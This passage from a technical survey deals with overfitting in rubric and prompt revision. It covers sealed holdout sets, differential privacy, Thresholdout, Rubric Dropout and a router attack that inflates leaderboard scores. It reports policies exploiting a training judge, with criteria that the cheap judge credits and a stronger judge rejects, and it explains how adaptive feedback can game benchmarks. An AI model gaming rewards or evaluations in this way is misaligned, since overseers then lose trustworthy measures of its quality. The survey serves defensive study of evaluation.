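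For example, over eight TREC runs with the smaller model, the sign test accepted two rewrites, both real improvements. Greedy acceptance took 22, four of them harmful, but gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 6.3 for the sign test. Many real improvements are too small to prove with 16 items, so a rule that requires proof rejects them.

The same rules had looked better on isolated decisions. When Hu and Tang drew fresh items for every decision, the average greedy choice on 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions compared with 44%. The changes it accepted were harmful about as often as those the greedy rule accepted. In a whole run on reused items, the current instruction's inflated score may also make greedy acceptance stricter, but Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect.

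Strict rules are more attractive when there is little left to gain. When no real improvement was available, Shawn's greedy loops still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw similar damage in exploratory runs on Banking77, but their preregistered runs didn't reproduce it.

The study did not include REUSE, which would need far more than 16 items. Even in the first round with four candidates, a candidate would need at least ten wins and almost no losses.

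The choice of rule should depend on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to claim that every revision was an improvement needs something like REUSE. If the goal is the best final system, a lenient rule and a final test on one unused set may work better. A false acceptance may do more harm when it changes a reward than when it changes an instruction. The next revision can undo a bad instruction, but in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, a policy trained on a bad reward model was hard to repair. None of these acceptance experiments trained a policy on the accepted revision, so it is unknown how much stricter the rule should be for reward changes.

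### Sealing a set when the criteria change

These paired tests assume that one fixed score applies to both systems, and revising a rubric breaks this assumption. The counting argument would still hold, because each message still determines both the evaluator and the policy. Ŝ(r_T, π_T) would therefore be close to S(r_T, π_T), with little inflation. But the developer would be comparing scores under two different standards. A useful test has to keep something fixed while the rubric changes, and there are at least two ways to do this.

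One way to use a held-out set is to test the evaluator itself against sealed human verdicts. Each sealed item consists of a prompt, an output and a person's verdict on whether the output meets a particular requirement. The system being tested is the judge together with the current wording of the criterion, and it passes an item if its verdict matches the person's. A revision wins an item when its verdict matches and the old version's did not. The sign test therefore uses only the outputs whose verdict the revision changed, and it tests whether the revision made the criterion more accurate.

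The revision in the earlier example changed 12% of the verdicts and raised accuracy by 6 points. With 1,000 sealed verdicts and one candidate at a time, REUSE can detect gains of about 3.5 points or more in its first test, so this revision should pass. By the tenth test, after four adoptions, the smallest detectable gain is about 6.3 points, and the same revision would often fail. The team should then collect new verdicts or submit only larger corrections.

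Much smaller sets can certify almost nothing. On the 20 cases that Fan and Yoon used, a rewording that changed four verdicts, all for the better, would still not pass a sign test at the 5% level, because a fair coin lands heads four times in a row with probability 1/16, or 6.25%.

A sealed set of verdicts certifies the judge only on the kind of outputs in the set, so the set too needs to include saved failures and outputs from several policies. It can't show that the policy has improved, or that the policy won't make an error that is absent from the sealed outputs.

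The other arrangement is to seal an evaluator along with the prompts, and test the policy. Before the first revision, the team fixes either a rubric and a judge model, which must be a saved copy, or a panel of people with written instructions. It can then revise the training reward freely, since that reward is now just part of how it produces candidate policies. After each round, the new and old policies answer the sealed prompts, the fixed evaluator scores both, and the team sees only the decision. REUSE's version for graded scores replaces the sign test with a lower confidence bound on the average difference.

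The OnlineRubrics experiments came close to this arrangement. Rezaei and colleagues scored the policy on separate prompts using the original human rubrics, but they could see all thirty scores. If they had released only whether each policy beat the previous best, and had stopped after five improvements, the one-bit bound on their 487 everyday prompts would have been about 13 points for the fifth improvement, with scores between 0 and 1. A paired test would do better, but sets of this size can't certify gains of a point or two after repeated use.

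A fixed evaluator can't detect errors that it shares with the training judge, and it may show no gain when a revision corrects a real gap in the original rubric. Using it alongside held-out verdicts addresses some of these problems, since the verdicts can support the correction even when the old rubric can't measure its effect.

### If the reviser reads the sealed outputs

Both arrangements fail if the reviser can read the sealed outputs. As noted earlier, a dozen characters of text are enough to loosen the error bound to 19 points with 1,000 items. The reviser may still write a criterion that holds generally, but the sealed score is no longer evidence of this, because a criterion fitted to those outputs would also score well on them.

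Lists of failed prompts, error summaries and scores for each criterion also add to the number of possible messages. Reading the current policy's new answers to sealed prompts is no safer, since the answers reveal the prompts. If a team abandons a run because of its sealed results and restarts from a better policy, that policy already depends on the set, so the team can't reset the count of rounds and adoptions without risking the guarantee.

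A reviser still has to read real outputs to find faults that nobody anticipated, so the team needs a separate development set. If someone has to investigate a result from the sealed set, the team can open that set, move its items to the development data and draw a new sealed set for later revisions.

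## What does adding noise protect against, and what does it cost?

A sealed set lasts longer if the developer receives only a few short results from it, but then the developer learns very little from each check. The alternative is to release ordinary scores with a little random noise added, so that no score depends much on any one item. The theory behind this comes from research on privacy.

### Differential privacy

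A procedure for answering questions about a data set has *differential privacy* if replacing any single item would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one item, and any set E of possible answer sequences,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε and δ measure privacy, rather than error and failure probability as in the earlier formulas. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one item can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. A small positive δ allows rare exceptions.

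Adding noise is the usual way to achieve this. In a set of 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, replacing one verdict moves any average by at most 0.001. If the procedure adds Laplace noise (symmetric, with exponential tails) of typical size 0.01, the answer has ε = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

Dwork and colleagues point out that anything computed from differentially private answers alone is also differentially private. So if a reviser sees only such answers, replacing any single item will barely change the next criterion the reviser writes, however cleverly the reviser uses the answers.

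The noise limits overfitting. Suppose the reviser has chosen a scoring function φ after seeing the noisy answers. If we had swapped one item in the set for a fresh one beforehand, the reviser would have chosen φ with almost the same probabilities, so φ can't favor the item in the set over the fresh one by much. On average over all such choices, φ's mean on the reused set exceeds its population mean by no more than about ε.

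The privacy guarantee weakens with each answer. If each of k answers has privacy level ε, the simplest bound for the whole sequence is kε. A tighter bound grows roughly with √k when ε is small, which is why adding noise allows many more questions than reusing the data without it.

### The transfer theorem

The swapping argument bounds only the average error, but a developer needs to know that a large error is unlikely in the run at hand. The *transfer theorem* provides that guarantee. If a procedure is differentially private and its answers are close to the sample averages, they are also close to the population means, even when each question depends on earlier answers.

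Dwork and colleagues proved the first version. Bassily and colleagues improved the rate and extended the theorem to other kinds of questions, summing it up as "stable algorithms cannot be wrong without realizing it." Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, gave a shorter proof with better constants. In their version, suppose that every answer is within α of the sample average, except with probability β. Then for any positive c and d, every answer is within

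α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population mean, except with probability β/c + δ/d.

The proof uses a thought experiment:

1. Let the whole exchange finish and write down every question and answer. Many different data sets could have produced this record, some more probably than others.
2. Draw a replacement data set according to those probabilities. The replacement and the record form a pair that is exactly as likely as the original pair, so the answers must usually be close to the replacement's averages too.
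3. The answers were already fixed when we drew the replacement. They can reliably be close to its averages only if they are close to the mean over all the data sets that fit the record.
4. Differential privacy means that the record says little about any one item. That mean is therefore within about e^ε − 1 of the population mean.

Only the fourth and last step uses privacy. In the coin-toss rubric, plain averages match the sample perfectly, so the first three steps hold. The fourth fails because the 250 exact agreement rates reveal a good deal about the verdicts. Among data sets that fit those rates, the combined rubric agrees with about 65.5% of verdicts, but in the population it agrees with 50%.

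### How much the error falls

Keeping a sequence of k answers at privacy level ε requires noise of about √k/(nε) in each answer, where n is the sample size. The answers then differ from the sample averages by about that much, and the sample averages differ from the population means by about ε. The total error is smallest when these two errors are equal, which makes it about k^(1/4)/√n. Reusing the sample without noise gives a worst-case error of about √(k/n).

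With 10,000 questions and 10,000 items, the plain rate is √1 = 1, which is uninformative because scores already lie between 0 and 1. The rate with noise is 10/100 = 0.1.

The 0.1 shows only how the error scales, because these rates leave out constants and logarithms. When we put n = k = 10,000 into the full bound that Jung and colleagues derived for Gaussian noise, the guaranteed error at 95% confidence is about 1, which is as useless as the bound without noise. Lowering it to 0.1 takes roughly 900,000 items. A fresh set for each question would take about 6.5 million, so noise saves a lot of data at that scale.

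Adding noise saves no data in smaller projects. At the same error and confidence, it needs less data than fresh sets only beyond about 300 questions, and by then either method needs around 140,000 items. A team with a few dozen revisions and a few hundred expert verdicts is far below both numbers. Jung and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this literature had had little effect on practice because earlier bounds required such large data sets. They also mention that Rogers and colleagues guess confidence intervals by rules of thumb and then certify them, which often beats the theoretical guarantees by orders of magnitude.

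### Thresholdout

Most of the cost comes from answering every question. A developer who already has a development set needs the sealed set only when the development figure is wrong. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, built a procedure called Thresholdout on this idea. It takes a development set, a sealed set, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and works as follows:

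1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T, which gives a noisy threshold.
2. When a question arrives, check the budget. If it has run out, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise compute the average on the development set and on the sealed set.
4. Draw new Laplace noise of scale 4σ and add it to the noisy threshold, for this comparison only.
5. If the two averages differ by no more than the result, return the development average exactly as it is.
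6. If they differ by more, return the sealed average plus Laplace noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw a new noisy threshold as in step 1.

In rubric revision, both sets can hold human verdicts on one requirement, and each question asks how often the judge agrees with them under the current wording. The reviser can read everything in the development set but nothing in the sealed set. Here is an invented run with T = 0.04 and a budget of ten:

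| Revision | Agreement, development set | Agreement, sealed set | Threshold after noise | Answer | Budget left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.043 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.84 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.041 | 0.826 | 9 |

The reviser never sees the third and fourth columns. After the first two revisions, the answer only confirms what the reviser already knew. After the third, it shows that most of the seven-point rise came from fitting the development verdicts, and it replaces the wrong estimate with a usable one.

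The Ladder releases a new score when a submission improves on the best so far, whereas Thresholdout releases one when the development set gives a misleading score. In principle, the number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the sealed set, provided that the number of serious overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the development score is too high. This version suits rubric revision because it uses none of the budget on revisions that do better on the sealed set than on the development set.

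### The synthetic experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and exceeded a minimum size in both sets. The analyst then combined the k attributes with the strongest training correlations by a simple vote.

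With an ordinary held-out set and k = 500, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, averaged over 100 runs. Its accuracy on fresh data was 50%. The held-out score was inflated because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes. Cross-validation would not have helped, since it also uses the same data to choose the attributes and to check the final classifier.

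The classifier no longer overfitted the held-out set when the analyst could access it only through Thresholdout. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 0.04, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy whenever it differs from the held-out accuracy by less than the threshold.

In another version, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal. A vote using only those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise did not hide the signal.

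These runs used less noise than the proof requires, and Gaussian noise instead of Laplace. They show that Thresholdout can work even when the theorem's conditions aren't met, at least against this one analyst.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem for Thresholdout requires about 1.4 million sealed items to guarantee, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, that the answers to 100 questions are all within 0.1 of the truth.

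The same procedure without noise would need about 1,700. Until the first warning, the reviser has seen only development figures, so there is one possible history and the bound for 100 questions fixed in advance applies. A threshold of 0.05 and a sampling error of at most 0.05 add up to the required 0.1. Counting histories, as REUSE does, therefore needs far less data when warnings are rare. Adding noise needs less data only when the budget B is very large, because its data requirement eventually grows with √B, while the requirement for counting grows in proportion to B.

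Protecting a small set of expert verdicts can also take too much noise to be practical. Thresholdout's privacy level is ε = 2B/(σn). With n = 200 sealed verdicts and a budget of B = 10, reaching ε = 0.1 takes a noise scale of σ = 1, so the typical noise would be as large as the whole range of scores.

Even without added noise, agreement rates on sets this small will often differ by chance. If the true agreement is 80% and both sets have 200 verdicts, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4 points, so a criterion that isn't overfit has about a one in three chance of exceeding a 4-point threshold. The sets stay the same from one revision to the next, so an unlucky split could use up the budget within a few questions, and the team would then have to collect new verdicts.

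The set may also contain fewer independent items than it appears to. Differential privacy hides one item at a time, but if ten outputs answer the same prompt, a criterion can be fitted to that prompt. The developer should therefore treat all ten as one item.

### Noise in the training reward

Noise in a reported score protects the data set behind it, whereas noise in the reward during training changes what the policy learns. *Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, tests one form of reward noise. At each training step, the method removes a new random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 outputs for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

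Adding noise is meant to make over-optimization harder. When the same criterion is rewarded at every step, so is any superficial trick that satisfies it. Suppose one output leads its group because of a single criterion worth 6 points, and another leads by the same amount through six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion is independently removed with a 50% chance, both outputs keep half their lead on average, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only once in 64. *Rubric Dropout* offers this kind of argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

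The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, using rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on separate benchmarks. The stronger judge did not supply the reward because it costs about 20 times as much per token.

Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% on difficult medical conversations near step 240, then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Every answer to these questions late in training reached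 the length limit, so truncation may account for part of the fall.

The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
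| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the peak. On the medical task, the 8-billion-parameter model's best checkpoints scored 31.2 without dropout, and 30.9 and 31.5 with it. A developer who paid for the stronger judge and stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have done as well, so dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

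Dropping half the criteria also left most of the exploitation in place. The share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% on the medical task and from 37.3% to 29.5% on the science task.

The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Almost every configuration had a single run, but the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout had two. One averaged 26.2, three points above the run without dropout, and the other averaged 23.1, which is no improvement. The science results at 8 billion parameters are more convincing, because scores rose by at least six points at both dropout rates.

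On the medical task, the paper also tested a slightly simplified version of Tyagi and colleagues' method, which favors criteria that distinguish the outputs. The method averaged 27.0, below the run with no intervention. Dropping 60% of the criteria also did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

A trick can survive dropout if several criteria reward it. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later pair of repeated medical runs, but in the earlier pair Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

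None of this carries a statistical guarantee. The policy still trains on every prompt and, over many steps, on every criterion, so dropout does not limit what the policy can learn about a reused set. The rubrics also stayed fixed in these experiments, and nobody has shown how dropout behaves when a reviser is changing the criteria.

### Noise matched to a judge's sensitivity

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, borrow the idea of calibrated noise for a different problem. A judge may change its score when someone reformats an answer without altering its content. Their method measures how much the scores in a batch move under such changes, shrinks all the scores towards a common center, and adds Gaussian noise. For a batch D and a randomly altered version D′, it guarantees that

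Pr[ ‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ ] ≤ δ

where M(D) is the list of adjusted scores, τ is the largest acceptable movement, and δ is now a failure probability.

The guarantee covers one fixed batch and the alterations the developer chose to test. It also covers unknown biases if their effect is no larger than the measured effect, but a developer usually can't check that. It doesn't cover new outputs, so a developer would have to measure the judge again as the policy changes. Feuer and colleagues say they make no claim about the judge's accuracy.

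The theorem sets a maximum for the noise, because independent noise in M(D) and M(D′) tends to move the two lists further apart. The guarantee would be easier to satisfy without noise. In differential privacy, by contrast, more noise gives more protection.

Most of the protection comes from shrinking the scores. Multiplying every score by 0.1 makes every unwanted movement ten times smaller, so with enough shrinking any judge can meet any tolerance. But it also makes the differences between good and bad answers ten times smaller. Training with GRPO would cancel the shrinking, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

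Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This shows how much of each judge's ranking the adjustment preserved, but not whether what it preserved agrees with people's judgments.

### Errors that noise leaves in place

In the earlier invented example, the reported score rose by 0.28, but the real gain was 0.08. At best, differentially private answers would remove the 0.06 of inflation, but they would leave the 0.06 from the change of standard and the 0.08 from exploited evaluator error.

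Adding noise doesn't reveal a change of standard, because the change affects all items alike. If a reviser deletes the criterion requiring a dosage warning, scores rise on the development set, the sealed set and fresh prompts. The two averages that Thresholdout compares still agree, so it returns the higher score without flagging the change.

Noise also cannot correct an evaluator that is wrong on the whole population, such as a judge that credits any answer that sounds confident. Sealed human verdicts can expose such a judge if the developer uses them to measure how often it agrees with people. Adding noise only lets the developer repeat this kind of check more often.

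## Do rubrics with many criteria weaken these safeguards?

The Ladder, which releases a new score only after a clear improvement, works because a single score between 0 and 1 can improve by a fixed step only a limited number of times. A rubric scores each policy on every criterion, so a policy that isn't the best so far under one set of weights may become the best if the weights can change. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove most of the Ladder's advantage.

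### Frontier capacity

Their setting is a leaderboard with d criteria. Each model has a *profile*, which lists its average loss on each criterion (lower is better). In every round, a developer submits a model and a user picks a weighting, meaning d non-negative weights that add up to 1. The leaderboard returns only an estimate of the lowest weighted loss among all the models submitted so far. Both the model and the weighting may depend on earlier estimates.

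Suppose there are two criteria and three models arrive in this order:

| Profile | Loss with weights (½, ½) | Loss with weights (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the weights stay equal, the second model beats the first by 0.1 and the third sets no record. If the user asks about the second criterion alone when the third model arrives, that model wins by 0.3, and the leaderboard has to release another number computed from the hidden data.

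*Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each one beats all earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some permitted weighting. The three profiles above form such a sequence for γ = 0.1. With one fixed weighting, the capacity is 1 + ⌊1/γ⌋, since each new profile lowers the best loss by at least γ. If users may ask about any single one of d criteria, it is 1 + d⌊1/γ⌋. If they may mix the criteria freely, it can grow exponentially with d. For 36 criteria and a margin of 1/48, or about 2 points, the capacity is 49 with a fixed weighting and 1,729 with single criteria. For free mixtures, Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 profiles.

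### From log k to √k

The theorem gives the number of hidden items needed to keep every reported best score accurate over k submissions, when users may choose any weighting. For a small fixed error and failure probability, the number grows like

- log k, for any fixed number of criteria
- √k, once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k.

Between these two cases, the sample size needed to handle adaptivity grows exponentially with d until it reaches the order of √k. Answering k arbitrary adaptive questions also requires a sample of that order, which the Ladder avoided by reporting only the best score.

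At k = 1,000,000 submissions, log₂ k is about 20 and √k is 1,000, but at k = 50 they are about 6 and 7. The two rates therefore barely differ for a small number of submissions. Because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, a developer can't use it to determine whether a 20-criterion rubric has few criteria or many. As with other adaptive questions, the √k rate requires added noise, so a leaderboard that releases exact averages may need data in proportion to k.

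The proof shows how to turn an accurate leaderboard into a device for answering any adaptive question:

1. Before seeing any data, choose a sequence of profiles b_t and weightings w_t in which each profile beats all the earlier ones by γ.
2. To ask for an unknown mean μ_t between −1 and 1, submit a model whose loss on every criterion is (1 − 2ρ) times its value in b_t, plus ρ(1 + μ_t), where ρ = γ/4.
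3. The added term is too small to overturn the margin, so the new model has the lowest loss under w_t and the leaderboard reports its score.
4. Subtract the known part of the score and rescale the rest to recover μ_t. If the leaderboard's error is at most ε, the error in μ_t is at most 4ε/γ.

In the example, γ is 0.1, so ρ is 0.025. The second profile with equal weights has a known part of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If the leaderboard reports 0.41, then μ is (0.41 − 0.38)/0.025 − 1 = 0.2.

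The developer can repeat this as many times as the frontier capacity allows, using earlier answers to choose later questions. The proof uses only weightings fixed in advance, so announcing a long list of them beforehand gives no protection. Naming only the winner, without the scores, doesn't help either. The developer can submit a model with the unknown mean alongside one with a known threshold, see which wins, and find the mean by binary search.

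### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also designed a method that needs about as little data as the lower bound allows. It can't just run the Ladder on whichever weighting the user requests. Suppose lower scores are better, the method has stored the profile (0, 1), and a new model with profile (1, 0) arrives while the user cares only about the first criterion. The Ladder would discard the new model because it scores worse on that criterion, but the model will be the best by a full point if the user later asks about the second.

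The *Frontier Ladder* therefore looks for the weighting under which a new model most improves on the stored profiles. If a noisy comparison finds that this improvement exceeds a threshold, it stores the model's profile with noise added. It answers every request from the stored profiles. Frontier capacity limits how many profiles it can store, and differential privacy makes the data requirement grow with roughly the square root of that number. When the capacity is larger than k, a simpler method that adds noise to each best score has a data requirement that grows with √k.

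### An attack on four benchmarks

To see whether real benchmarks are vulnerable, Allouah and Duchi used published results from four multi-task tests of language models. For each test, they chose two strong models that made different mistakes and created thousands of *routers*. Each router randomly assigns every prompt to one of the two models and keeps those assignments fixed. On average, a router performs midway between the two models.

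The attacker submits all the routers and keeps those that look good according to the feedback. A final router sends each prompt to the model that most of the kept routers chose. This is the majority-vote attack with routers in place of criteria.

The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. *Scalar feedback* releases a router's overall score only when it sets a record. *Pareto feedback* releases the router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all the tasks and better on at least one.

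| Benchmark (number of criteria) | Gap, Pareto | Gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities (5) | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench (6) | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite (10) | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (6) | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the best overall result published from the reused examples and the best result on the held-out examples. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap over 250 random splits of the data. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused examples but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out examples in any trial.

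Part of each gap is ordinary sampling error. On HELM Lite, scalar feedback released almost no random routers (0.008 per trial on average), so the attack can explain very little of the 2-point gap. Pareto feedback released about 13,000. The difference between the Pareto and scalar gaps, which ranges from 2.5 to 8.5 points, better measures what richer feedback adds.

Scalar feedback also produced many false winners on three of the benchmarks. Unlike the Ladder, it reported every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with scalar feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback, where an improvement under any one weighting was enough. Larger margins lowered the rates further, but they can also hide real improvements.

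The attacker submitted 2,048 models on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, nearly all of them random. Allouah and Duchi say their results don't establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development. The reassuring studies of ImageNet and Kaggle don't answer that question, because a researcher who follows one overall score gets much less feedback than one who follows many.

### Rubric weights

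Allouah and Duchi studied benchmarks, so applying their result to rubric rewards is an inference. Each new policy is like a submitted model, its scores on the criteria form a profile, and a reviser who changes the weights is like a user choosing a weighting. A reviser who sees every criterion's score on a sealed set can calculate the total under any weights, which is at least as much feedback as the theorem assumes.

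Changing the weights does limited harm by itself. For a policy fixed in advance, the error in a weighted average can't exceed the largest error among its criteria. With 1,000 prompts and 20 criteria, the error bound for all possible weightings at once is 5.8 points, compared with 4.3 for a single score. The larger danger is that the reviser uses the scores to decide what to train next, then repeats this on the same prompts.

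Even one comparison can mislead if the reviser picks the weights afterwards. Suppose two policies are equally good on 20 criteria, and on each criterion they get different verdicts for 20% of 1,000 prompts. The measured difference on one criterion then has a standard error of 1.4 points. If these errors are independent, the new policy will lead by about 2.6 points on average on its best criterion, and a reviser who puts all the weight on that criterion will report the lead as a gain. With equal weights, the standard error of the overall difference is 0.3 points.

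Real training loops are probably milder than the worst case because they check dozens of policies rather than thousands. But a reviser can also add criteria, which the theorem does not account for. Some automatic tools already use many definitions of the best candidate. The prompt optimizer in *GEPA* (2025) records the highest score on each example and favors candidates that lead on many of them. Hu and Tang found that their winner's-curse formula did not predict how much GEPA's scores were overstated, because GEPA had already selected its pool of candidates on the validation set.

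### Fixing the weights and reporting one total

A developer can return to the single-score case by fixing the weights and releasing only the total, but both steps are needed. If the reviser can request totals under 20 suitably different weightings, they can solve for all 20 criterion scores. If the weights are fixed but the reviser sees every criterion's score, the extra scores can still guide the next revision.

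A schedule of weights lies in between. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained story-writing models on 13 criteria, adding one every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight and the earlier ones shared the rest. They used this schedule for the training reward, but if a leaderboard followed it, the 13 weightings would allow up to 13 times as many records as a single weighting. With a margin of 5 points, there could be at most 260 records after the first model instead of 20.

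Fixing the written weights also doesn't fully determine how much each criterion counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the difference between the judge's average scores for outputs that meet it and outputs that don't. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.1 for one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the first counts four times as much at equal weight. Rewording a criterion or updating the judge can change this ratio, so the developer has to freeze the wording and the judge as well.

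The total score gives the reviser little help in finding a fault. If a policy improves by 5 points on completeness and gets 5 points worse on safety, an equally weighted total doesn't change. Motwani and colleagues calculated how much information is lost when a judge compares two outputs and gives only an overall verdict. When all K criteria count equally and neither output is a clear favorite, that verdict carries about 1/K² as much information about one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone. With ten criteria, it would take about 100 overall verdicts to learn as much about one criterion as a single verdict on it would show. That estimate is optimistic because it treats the differences on the other nine criteria as known.

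The development set can supply much of the missing detail, though its scores may be inflated. The training weights can also keep changing while the weights for the sealed score stay fixed. Fan and Yoon adjust their weights using errors in outputs collected during training, which requires no access to a sealed set. They pool criteria into groups because errors on any one criterion are too sparse to guide its weight, and they never let a desirable criterion outweigh an essential one of the same kind. Adapting the weights mattered more than rewording the criteria in their tests on dental questions, but less in their tests on medical conversations. A developer who also froze the training weights would lose this benefit.

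### Enlarging the sealed set

A team that wants reliable scores for every criterion can collect more data instead. If it reuses one large set, the noise needed for the √k guarantee can hide small changes on individual criteria. Using a fresh set for each revision avoids that noise and makes the number of prompts needed easy to calculate. For 50 revisions and 20 criteria that apply to every prompt, 530 new prompts per revision are enough to keep all 1,000 scores within 10 points of their population means, with 95% confidence. The total is 26,500 prompts, compared with 19,000 for the overall scores alone.

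With fresh data, the extra detail therefore requires only about 40% more prompts, because the team can use one set to answer all 20 questions about the same policy. But an error of 10 points is too large for most revisions, and halving it takes four times as many prompts. Rubrics written for individual prompts are harder still, because a criterion that applies to only one prompt has no average to estimate. The team would have to group similar criteria first, and would then miss faults that affect only one criterion in a group.
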